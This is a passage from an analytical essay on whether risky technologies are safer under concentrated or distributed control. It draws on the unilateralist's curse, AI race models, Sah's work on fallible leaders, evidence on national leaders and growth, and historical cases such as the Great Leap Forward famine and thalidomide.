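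Baldava approximated the thresholds in the table from the experimental data, for a prize of one cent. The error rates follow from these thresholds if every member of a group uses the same one.

| Group size | Average threshold people used | Best threshold | Wrongly opens B, at people's threshold | Wrongly opens B, at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
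| 40 | 77% | 96% | 89% | 6% |

On these figures, people in groups of three were about as careful as they should have been, but they hardly adjusted to larger groups. Raising the prize to a dollar increased their threshold by only about four points. The real error rates would be higher, because people varied a lot and the least cautious member decides for everyone.

Hypothetical scenarios and a one-dollar prize are very different from the release of a transformative technology. But the correction was fairly easy to make in the games, because players knew how reliable their clues were and had nothing to gain by acting first.

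### Whether unilateral action has mostly done good

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that the principle of conformity would have improved history. Dissidents and visionaries often made progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also write that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for the argument.

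One possible reply is that people remember unilateral successes better than failures. Another is that people in the past deferred too much to authority, and the curse partly offset this bias. The draft also suggests that the successes may have been luck. If the many separate gambles on science were really one large gamble, centuries of success might show only that one gamble succeeded. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if people still defer too much, adopting it could make matters worse.

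Bostrom and colleagues also suggest counting the votes of outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. This reconciles his case with the principle but weakens it somewhat as a constraint, because someone whose colleagues would all vote against them can usually imagine a more supportive group of voters.

A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs. One commenter replies that this may be true until it suddenly stops being true, because technology is entering a different phase. Another answers that people in every era could have said the same.

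The history of unilateral action cannot settle this if the worst losses are rare. Suppose each unilateral step has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The average result is a loss of about 9 per step, yet 50 steps would produce no loss about 61 per cent of the time. The history is therefore good evidence about steps whose harm stays limited, such as publishing an unpopular theory, but weak evidence about steps that could cause an irrecoverable loss.

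### Whether rational agents escape it

The curse depends on agents following their own judgment without asking why nobody else has acted. Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each one's judgment is right 75 per cent of the time. If all of them follow their own judgment, a scientist who favours publishing makes a difference only when the other four are against it. Given all five judgments, the chance that publishing is beneficial is then only 1 in 28, so the scientist should not publish.

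But if every scientist reasons this way and keeps quiet, no one can infer anything about the others' views from their silence, and each should rely on their own judgment again. In one stable solution, each scientist who favours publishing does so with a probability of 43 per cent.

| Rule for five scientists | Harmful discovery published | Beneficial discovery not published |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 76% | 0.1% |
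| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 14% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

As the number of careful scientists grows, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery levels off at about 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty, so rationality weakens the curse considerably. But the five careful scientists still make more mistakes on average than one would alone, and far more than they would by voting. Each also needs to know how many others could publish and how reliable those others are. The experiments suggest that most people do not make this kind of adjustment.

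### Where institutions already help

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often make the curse harmless in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to detect such problems. Markets similarly encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. In both cases, many people can start a project, but none can impose it on everyone.

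Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. For instance, the usual safety reviews were not designed for experiments that might make a flu virus more dangerous, and governments in the 1920s had little ability to deal with leaded petrol. A transformative technology may involve all three at once. The reply means that the curse applies to fewer cases, but they are the ones where people most need to know whether somebody can stop a mistake.

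### When developers race

Developers who want to win have another reason to go ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. They suggest that the model also fits other technologies where coming first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its technology succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, winning depends much more on capability than on lowering safety.

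If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the calculation is as follows.

1. All teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ.
3. It might have won anyway, and its technology would then be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.
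4. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that is 1 or more, every team chooses full safety.

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to keep its own project safe. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
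| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. But extra teams can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams but 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

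Armstrong and colleagues also find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But making capabilities public is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. If µ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and there are two teams, the risk is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when they are private. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that teams compete less when publicity reveals a wide gap between them, but may cut corners to get ahead when it reveals that they are close.

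Secrecy can also make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The paper also reports another drawback of having more firms, found by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: dividing a fixed pool of resources among them shifts those resources towards speed.

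Other extensions change who bears the risk or what happens to the profits. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers work through many rounds, and those who ignore safety save money and move faster but bear the risk themselves. This model fits harm confined to the developer better than harm that spreads, although the paper reports that its results stay the same when the damage reaches others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the shared disaster and adds a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise could make developers mind a rival's victory less, which would have the same effect as lower enmity.

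*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the models. Participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a large lead may make the leader more cautious but its rivals more reckless.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is in anyone's interest. Supporters of a race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how one side's racing encourages the other to race. If so, developers could slow down without a common ruler, provided they recognised their own interests. The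 behaviour of the lagging participants in the experiment suggests that this would be difficult.

All these models support having fewer developers or less rivalry between them. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can make its technology perfectly safe by going slowly enough, which nobody can do if some dangers are unknown. Ending the race would remove the incentive to cut corners, but it wouldn't reveal those dangers. If the best attainable safety level were 0.9, a lone developer would still cause a disaster one time in ten.

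### A world that one person could destroy

Everyone in the models so far would prefer to avoid a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a technology that would let the few people who want a disaster cause one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to require materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know beforehand that there was no easy way to make a bomb from common ones.

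Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some would welcome destruction. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

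He suggests that if it is true, stability might require much stronger global government and extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden activity, and officers intervene before anyone can finish a weapon.

The main objection is that any worldwide enforcer risks lock-in, because whoever ran such a system could use it to crush all opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and concedes that even building the system without switching it on would carry some risk.

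The system would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million would use a black ball, a population of 8 billion would include about 8,000 such people. Policing that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. The officers could also look only for dangers that somebody had recognised. Bostrom includes technologies whose inventors would destroy civilisation without suspecting any risk, and watching those inventors would not help if the police did not suspect it either.

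Narrower controls may be enough for weapons that need scarce materials and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do. Universal surveillance would have a clear advantage only if a weapon needed nothing scarce, and nobody can know in advance whether such a weapon is possible.

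## Good and bad leaders: the spread of outcomes under concentrated control

Giving one party sole control of a technology prevents others from releasing it by mistake, but the outcome then depends on who that party is. The models of approval and of the unilateralist's curse mostly treat decision-makers as equally able. Real leaders differ a great deal, and it is hard to tell beforehand which will do well.

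### Sah's investment managers

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, considers a society in which "preceptors" hold authority. This is his word for people such as planners, senior officials and political leaders. The fewer preceptors a society has, the more centralised it is. All preceptors make mistakes, some more than others, and people can only partly judge these differences before giving them power.

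Sah compares a society's capital, including its people's skills, to money looked after by one or more investment managers. He assumes at first that the society picks managers at random, that they work independently, and that the size of the sum doesn't affect how well a manager performs. The average return is then the same with one manager as with ten, but a bad manager who is one of ten can damage only a tenth of the money instead of all of it. If a single manager's return has a standard deviation of σ, the return with n managers has one of σ/√n, so the spread with ten managers is less than a third of the spread with one.

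Sah says that, other things being equal, human error makes results more variable when fewer people hold authority. A centralised society may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, whom many people credit with his country's success, or one like Idi Amin of Uganda. Sah does not claim that centralised and decentralised societies have the same average results in practice.

As with committees, shared mistakes reduce the benefit of having more managers. If any two managers' returns have a correlation of 0.5, having ten managers instead of one reduces the spread by only about a quarter. A sole leader who tries ten versions of a technology in ten provinces faces a similar limit, because the same person would choose all ten versions and appoint the people in charge, making the versions more likely to fail together.

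Differences in ability can also persist through appointments. Sah describes a model he developed with Stiglitz in which good managers are more likely than bad ones to choose good successors. When one manager fills many posts, the whole organisation tends to become either very good or very bad. If each extra good manager adds less than the one before, this wider spread also lowers average output.

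### When a wide spread lowers the average

A similar loss occurs if a society's performance collapses once its capital falls below some threshold. In Sah's example, a country's credit rating drops sharply. Borrowing then stays very expensive for years, firms shelve their projects, and industry and finance suffer severe damage.

Suppose a society starts with capital of 100, and leaders are equally likely to be good or bad. A good leader in sole charge adds 60, and a bad one destroys 40. The society then gains 10 a year for ten years, but only if its capital is still above 65.

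With one leader, capital is equally likely to be 160 or 60 when the leader leaves, and only 160 allows further growth, to 260. The average final result is ½ × 260 + ½ × 60, or 160. With ten leaders, each running a tenth of the society, capital falls below 65 only if all ten are bad, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The average final result rises to just under 210, even though each leader is still as likely to be bad as good.

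A threshold can also favour a single leader. If the society needed capital of at least 115 before it could grow, a sole leader would get it there half the time. Ten leaders would succeed only if at least six were good, which happens 38 per cent of the time, and the average final result would be 148, compared with 160 under a sole leader. A society that will fail without good luck may therefore do best with a wide spread of outcomes, although the same spread is dangerous for one that is doing tolerably well.

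### Coordination and careful selection

Supporters of central authority have long argued that one decision-maker can coordinate things that several decision-makers cannot. Lenin hoped that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory". Soviet planners expected collective farms to gain enough from shared machinery and central decisions to make up for weaker incentives.

Sah accepts that coordination brings gains but thinks they are limited. Coordination requires communication, which distorts information, and it causes delay because some decisions must wait for others. A threshold can also cancel the gains. If coordination added 4 to the capital left by either kind of leader, a bad leader would still leave only 64, and the average final result would rise from 160 to 164.

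Another argument is that a society will choose its leaders more carefully if it has only a few. China selected a small class of powerful officials by examination for about two thousand years, and emperors sometimes examined the candidates themselves. In the example, if careful selection raised the chance of getting a good leader from 50 to 75 per cent, a sole leader would do as well on average as ten chosen at random.

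Sah gives several reasons to doubt that selection works so well. Once people understand an examination, more of them pass because they paid for coaching. Selection methods also change more slowly than the abilities a society needs, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities those will be. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include someone with those abilities.

The last reason applies especially to effects nobody has imagined. People choosing the leader in 1912 would probably have looked for someone who understood chemistry or farming, and would have had no reason to ask about life in coastal waters.

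### Confined and spreading harm

Sah's managers can lose only the money they manage. Suppose ten holders each control a tenth of a technology's use, and each is equally likely to gain an amount equal to that tenth or to lose the tenth. Society then loses half or more of the total only if at least eight holders fail, which has a probability of 5.5 per cent. With one holder, the probability is 50 per cent. (The chance of gaining half or more falls in the same way.)

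When a single failure ruins everyone, ten holders avoid ruin only if all ten succeed, so the probability of ruin is 99.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for one holder. The holders are as able as before, but the conclusion reverses because the harm spreads.

Many harms lie between these extremes and become ruinous only after several holders fail. The table gives the chance of ruin for different numbers of failures, including a case where each holder fails only one time in ten.

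| Arrangement | Each holder fails half the time | Each holder fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, whose failure is ruinous | 50% | 10% |
| Ten holders, one failure is ruinous | 99.9% | 65% |
| Ten holders, two failures are ruinous | 98.9% | 26% |
| Ten holders, three failures are ruinous | 94.5% | 7% |
| Ten holders, six failures are ruinous | 38% | 0.01% |
| Ten holders, eight failures are ruinous | 5.5% | Less than 0.001% |

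In the first column, ten holders are safer than one if it takes at least six failures to cause ruin. In the second column, the threshold is three, because it falls as holders become more reliable. An organism that could spread everywhere from a single release belongs in the second row. A gas that does serious damage only when many countries emit it belongs further down.

All ten holders in the table can proceed. Adding people who can only stop a holder creates no new source of failure. So where harm spreads, the calculation supports limiting how many parties can release the technology, but not how many can object.

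### What happens when leaders die

A bad economy can bring a leader down, so comparing growth under different leaders does not show that the leaders caused the difference. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 suitable deaths. They left out assassinations, which economic or political trouble might have provoked.

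For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. The variance of these changes was 31 per cent higher than that of changes in the same countries at other times, whereas it should have been no higher if leaders made no difference. They estimate from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. When they repeated the test as though each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

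On average, the leaders' deaths had almost no effect on growth. Some countries grew faster afterwards and others more slowly, as one would expect if successors were generally neither better nor worse than the leaders they replaced.

The effect came from autocracies, where an improvement of one standard deviation in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country's income about a fifth higher. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, though Jones and Olken warn that any single case may be a coincidence. They detected no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effects were stronger where there were no political parties or legislature.

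Jones and Olken could have missed a modest effect in democracies because their sample is small. They also found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, but they point out that wars may be too rare for such a test to detect any, which makes their evidence weakest for disasters.

A later study, *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021), reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Berry and Fowler tested whether outcomes differed between leaders by more than chance would produce, and found that political leaders had significant effects, particularly outside democracies.

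### Telling good leaders from lucky ones

One can know that leaders matter without knowing which leaders are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950, using methods developed for judging teachers by their pupils' test scores. They adjusted growth under each leader for growth in the same region at the same time and for growth under the country's other leaders. They then shrank each estimate towards zero, by more if the country's growth was erratic or the leader's term was short.

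Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data. The 44 include Lee Kuan Yew and Idi Amin, but also many obscure leaders. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, is not among the 44, partly because growth was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders who changed their countries permanently, and Deng may be one of them.

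They also tested the usual way of judging leaders, by average growth during their time in office. In simulations where each leader's true effect on growth was known, this average was typically off by 3.2 percentage points. An estimate that treated all leaders as equally good was off by only 1.5 points, and the best method was off by 1.3.

This is because luck and other temporary influences affect growth much more than leaders do. The table shows the standard deviation of each source of growth, in percentage points a year.

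| Source of differences in growth | Autocracies and countries in transition | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the leader | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Lasting features of the country | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Passing influences and errors in the data | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Leader quality varies somewhat more in autocracies, but that difference could be due to chance, unlike the difference in the last row. The figures also imply how long it takes to judge a leader. The variance in average growth due to passing influences is inversely proportional to a leader's years in office. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, an autocrat would have to govern for about 14 years, and a democratic leader for about six, before leader quality explained as much of the variation in average growth as passing influences did.

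Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter, and their estimate of how much leaders vary is close to Jones and Olken's. But their results strengthen Sah's assumption that people can hardly judge leaders' abilities before giving them power, since growth data seldom reveal those abilities even afterwards.

### Autocracies and democracies

Sah offered no statistical test of his argument. He observed that most developing countries since the Second World War had highly centralised governments, and that most of them had done badly despite a few famous successes. That answers people who cite only Singapore or South Korea as evidence for centralised control, but a low average outcome would explain the pattern just as well as a wide spread of outcomes would.

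Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested the idea directly and found that growth rates varied more under centralised rule, both between countries and within the same country over time. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance of growth they found was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, so the standard deviation was about twice as large.

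Such comparisons cannot show that autocracy causes the variation, because stable countries may be more likely to become democracies. In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple examined how much each country's growth fluctuated within each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. They counted a country as democratic only if it was a democracy throughout the decade. After allowing for factors such as geography, religion and legal traditions, they found that democracy reduced the standard deviation of yearly growth by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the decade.

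Millemaci and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of democracy by using exposure to the medieval Church, whose marriage rules may have weakened clans and so encouraged participatory government. The estimates ranged from 2 to 9 points, but they are valid only if this exposure affects the stability of growth through democracy alone. When they left out rich countries, democracies still appeared more stable in every decade, but in several decades the difference could have been due to chance.

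The wider spread among autocracies may arise because some autocrats care about their country's distant future and others do not. In *Have autocrats governed for the long term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple used public investment to check a statistical measure of this concern, and concluded that it does not explain the spread well. Policy stability is a better candidate. *Democracy and policy stability* reports that tax, spending and trade policies change less over time in democracies, and that this accounts for much of their steadier output.

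The assumption that averages are equal probably does not hold for countries. Millemaci and colleagues cite recent work, including a study by Acemoglu and co-authors, which finds that countries grow faster after becoming democracies. Markus Eberhardt reaches the same conclusion and reports that it holds even when he greatly changes which countries he includes. If they are right, autocracy has a wider spread of outcomes without a higher average to compensate.

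Partial change may be worse than either extreme. In *The Political U* (2022), Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio studied 162 countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that regimes between autocracy and democracy had long-run incomes about 20 per cent lower, mainly because of political instability. A society that gives up central control without a stable replacement could therefore be worse off on average, even if more people share authority.

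Democracy is also an imperfect measure of distributed control, because citizens do not each run a separate part of the country the way Sah's managers do. Democracies differ from autocracies largely because courts, legislatures and voters can restrain the leader. Jones and Olken found stronger effects for autocrats without a legislature, which suggests that other people's power to stop a leader narrows the spread of outcomes, but does not show that giving many people the power to proceed would also narrow it.

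### Chief executives

Some chief executives have far more power than others, so companies could offer a similar test, but Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance at all. This may be because boards, lenders and competitors restrain most of them, or because firms replace chief executives with similar people. Jones and Olken note that comparing successive leaders can miss even a large effect if the leaders are much alike.

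Even if powerful chief executives did make results more variable, share returns would be a poor measure of the danger to society. They measure what investors gain or lose, and leave out harm to other people unless the firm has to pay for it. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies also loses very little when one of them fails, and might reasonably want every chief executive to take large risks, as long as the average return was good. People exposed to a harm that spreads through society have no similar way to limit their losses.

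### From growth rates to an unprecedented technology

National statistics mostly describe harm that stays within a country. Amin's misrule badly damaged Uganda, but other countries could keep growing. The figures therefore support distributed control for technologies whose failures stay local, but they cannot show which arrangement is safer when one failure could reach everyone.

The growth figures also describe losses from which countries can recover. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year afterwards. Easterly and Pennings left out years in which income per person changed by more than 40 per cent, such as those of the Rwandan genocide and the Gulf War in Iraq, because a few extreme figures could dominate the results and sources disagree about them. This is sensible when estimating a typical leader's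 effect, but it removes the cases closest to ruin. Autocracies may also exaggerate their growth, which would make bad leaders look better than they were.

Of these findings, the difficulty of recognising a good leader applies best to a new technology. Countries have had thousands of leaders and publish growth figures every year, yet observers still cannot tell whether most leaders helped or harmed growth. Someone in sole control of an unprecedented technology may make the decisive choice only once. Proposing to give one person control because they are unusually wise or careful relies on a judgement that people can rarely make even about former presidents.

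## Noticing and correcting harms nobody predicted

People can rarely tell good leaders from lucky ones, so a society may gain more from catching mistakes than from trying to appoint someone who will not make them. Many defenders of distributed control start from this idea. They argue that unforeseen effects first appear in particular places, where residents know about them before any central authority does. They add that when many people try different things, everyone can learn what no planner could have worked out beforehand.

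### Local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind holds all the knowledge a society needs. A group of experts may hold the scientific part, though somebody has to choose the experts. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that may matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on it.

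Hayek thought the man on the spot could learn from prices what he still needed to know about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why. Prices work less well for unforeseen harm. A farmer pays for nitrogen fertiliser but not for the coastal water it spoils, so the fertiliser costs the same however many fish die. Bocconi University's essay notes that economists' figures for productivity growth have the same flaw, because they treat an input that is costly to society as if it were free. Fishermen would know about the dead fish before any ministry did, but they would need something other than prices to make the farmers stop.

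In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials govern a society by replacing complicated local arrangements with standard ones that they can record. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to treat a forest as a quantity of saleable timber, and planted single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, and the damage to the soil became clear only with the next, about a century after the planting began. Scott argues that every formal plan relies on practical know-how that it leaves out, which is why workers can almost halt a factory by following the rules exactly.

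Levy (2010) distinguishes Scott's argument from Hayek's because Scott's planners, besides lacking information, reshape society until they can understand it, often well enough for their own purposes. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, nevertheless treats Scott's book as the final stage of the Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning. Scott denies making a case for free markets, because large firms also impose uniformity. If he is right, ten firms that all sell the same product may use no more local knowledge than one ministry.

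### Criticism and experiment

People who notice a harm also have to be free to say so. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong. He observed that everyone admits to being fallible, but few people allow for it in practice. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether his measures work, because people are afraid to complain. He added that a sweeping reform upsets so many people that its leaders learn to ignore complaints, including justified ones.

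Mill valued variety as well as criticism, and in a later chapter of *On Liberty* he called for "different experiments of living" so that people could find out in practice which ways of life were worth having. Variety also makes it easier to trace a harm to its cause. Suppose five of ten river valleys adopt a new fertiliser, and fish then die in exactly those five. If the deaths were unrelated to the fertiliser and equally likely to strike any five valleys, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 252. But if all ten valleys had adopted it in the same year and fish had died in all of them, a hot summer would explain the deaths just as well.

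The comparison would fail if pollution from one valley reached the others. Mill's argument has a similar limit, since he defended only experiments "short of injury to others". His case for variety therefore applies much better to harm that stays confined than to harm that spreads.

Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time, because nobody can tell which measure caused which result if everything changes at once. Scott similarly suggests, in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Take small steps*, that reformers should presume they cannot know the consequences, make a small change, and observe the results before planning the next one. He also tells them to favour changes they can reverse. A sole ruler could follow all of this advice, so it supports distributed control only if sole rulers are less likely to follow it. Popper's point about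 frightened critics is one reason to expect that they are.

### Projects that are easy to correct

David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of controlling a technology too early or too late, later studied which technologies are hardest to correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he used: a long wait before the project is running, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. In 1992 he applied them to nuclear power, high-rise buildings assembled from standard parts, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects can be cheap to run, but mistakes in them are slow and expensive to correct. Where nobody knows what correction will cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since people can abandon them without losing much.

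The Haber-Bosch process is partly flexible by this standard. A farmer can spread less fertiliser next spring, but a population that has grown because of the extra food cannot easily do without it.

Collingridge thought that trial-and-error learning works best when several interest groups share power and each has a veto. No group can then commit everyone to a huge project without the others' consent. But the same vetoes could protect a harmful practice that has already started, as with Coleman's farmers. Genus and Stirling add that he did not explain how to decide in advance who would be affected, or how to give those people real influence.

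Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that societies should rely more on recovering from mistakes than on preventing them. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his summary of the choice: "trial and error, and trial without error". His main premise was that taking risks makes people safer in the long run, because they learn from accidents and become richer, and wealth helps protect them even against dangers nobody has imagined.

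In the Cato Institute's review of Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman agrees that richer societies have generally been safer, but notes that people lived much longer in Utah than in wealthier Nevada. He thinks prevention suits familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and resilience suits unfamiliar ones. This division does not address technologies that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. Wildavsky accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people in a precarious situation need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. But nobody can anticipate a harm that no one has thought of, and resilience does not help if that harm is irrecoverable.

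### What correction requires

*Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the knowledge people need to manage a danger from the control they need. For harms that nobody predicted, the argument for learning by trial and error depends on five conditions:

- somebody can see the harm;
- somebody can trace it to its cause;
- it develops slowly enough for people to respond;
- people can reverse it, or at least stop it from growing;
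- those who know about it can act, or can persuade someone else to act.

Nitrogen pollution met only some of these conditions. Fishermen could see dead fish, but the cause might be hundreds of miles upstream, on farms they had no power over. One missing condition is enough to prevent correction. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, all five would be met about a third of the time.

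The table describes four well-documented cases, chosen because control was arranged differently in each.

| Case | Who could proceed | Who could stop it | Who noticed | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward famine | China's central government | The same government | Villagers and some officials | About two years from the start of the famine |
| Thalidomide | Drug firms, in most countries | The firms and national governments | Doctors in several countries | Four years from first sale to withdrawal in West Germany |
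| Leaded petrol | Fuel and chemical companies | National governments | Factory workers, doctors and later a geochemist | 72 years from the first deaths to the final American ban on its use in road vehicles |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | Each government at home, and all of them jointly by treaty | Atmospheric scientists | 13 years from the first warning to a treaty, and 22 to a near-complete phase-out in rich countries |

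### The Great Leap Forward famine

Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China quickly. The campaign reorganised work rather than introducing an invention, but it shows what can happen when one authority controls a change to a whole society. The state controlled the harvest, banned private grain stores and markets, and stopped peasants from leaving their villages. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

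Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that even at the worst point, the countryside as a whole had kept almost three times as much food as people needed to stay alive. They also found that, unlike in other years, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person. They attribute this to a system in which the government took a larger share of the grain from productive regions, set each region's quota in advance based on past harvests, and could not easily adjust the quotas when a harvest fell short.

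Grain quotas based on expected harvests could starve the more productive of two regions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the regions are equally populous and each needs 55 units of grain to survive. The state expects 200 units from region A and 120 from region B, so it sets quotas of 110 and 30 to leave each with 90. Both harvests then turn out a fifth smaller than expected, at 160 and 96. After the state takes its quotas, A keeps 50 and B keeps 66. The average of 58 is enough to live on, but people in A starve, although they grew far more than people in B.

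Meng and colleagues estimate that this policy explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They checked their results using production estimates based on weather and land, because officials had exaggerated harvests. They also counted how many people born around the time of the famine were still alive in each county in 1990. The evidence still rests on correlations between regions and does not rule out other causes. Meng and colleagues cite another study, for example, that attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism.

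Marginal Revolution's *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) recommends research on the famine as an applied study of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, another critic of planning. But the centre's lack of information was only part of the problem. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him. Deaths peaked the following spring. This sequence fits Popper's account of rulers who discourage criticism better than Hayek's account of statistics that leave out local detail.

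Scott uses the Leap as an example of a disaster that required four things: a simplified official picture of society, excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. The villagers' knowledge did them little good because they could not stop the state from taking their grain.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves. Concentrated control made a rescue on that scale possible, but only after a long delay. The government then kept much the same quota system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. In Wildavsky's terms, it became more resilient but not much better at anticipation.

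Markets do not guarantee relief either. Meng and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's finding that the 1943 Bengal famine occurred partly because rural labourers could not afford food from regions with a surplus.

### Thalidomide

The West German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Other firms sold it abroad, and many countries did not require them to show a regulator that it was safe. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs.

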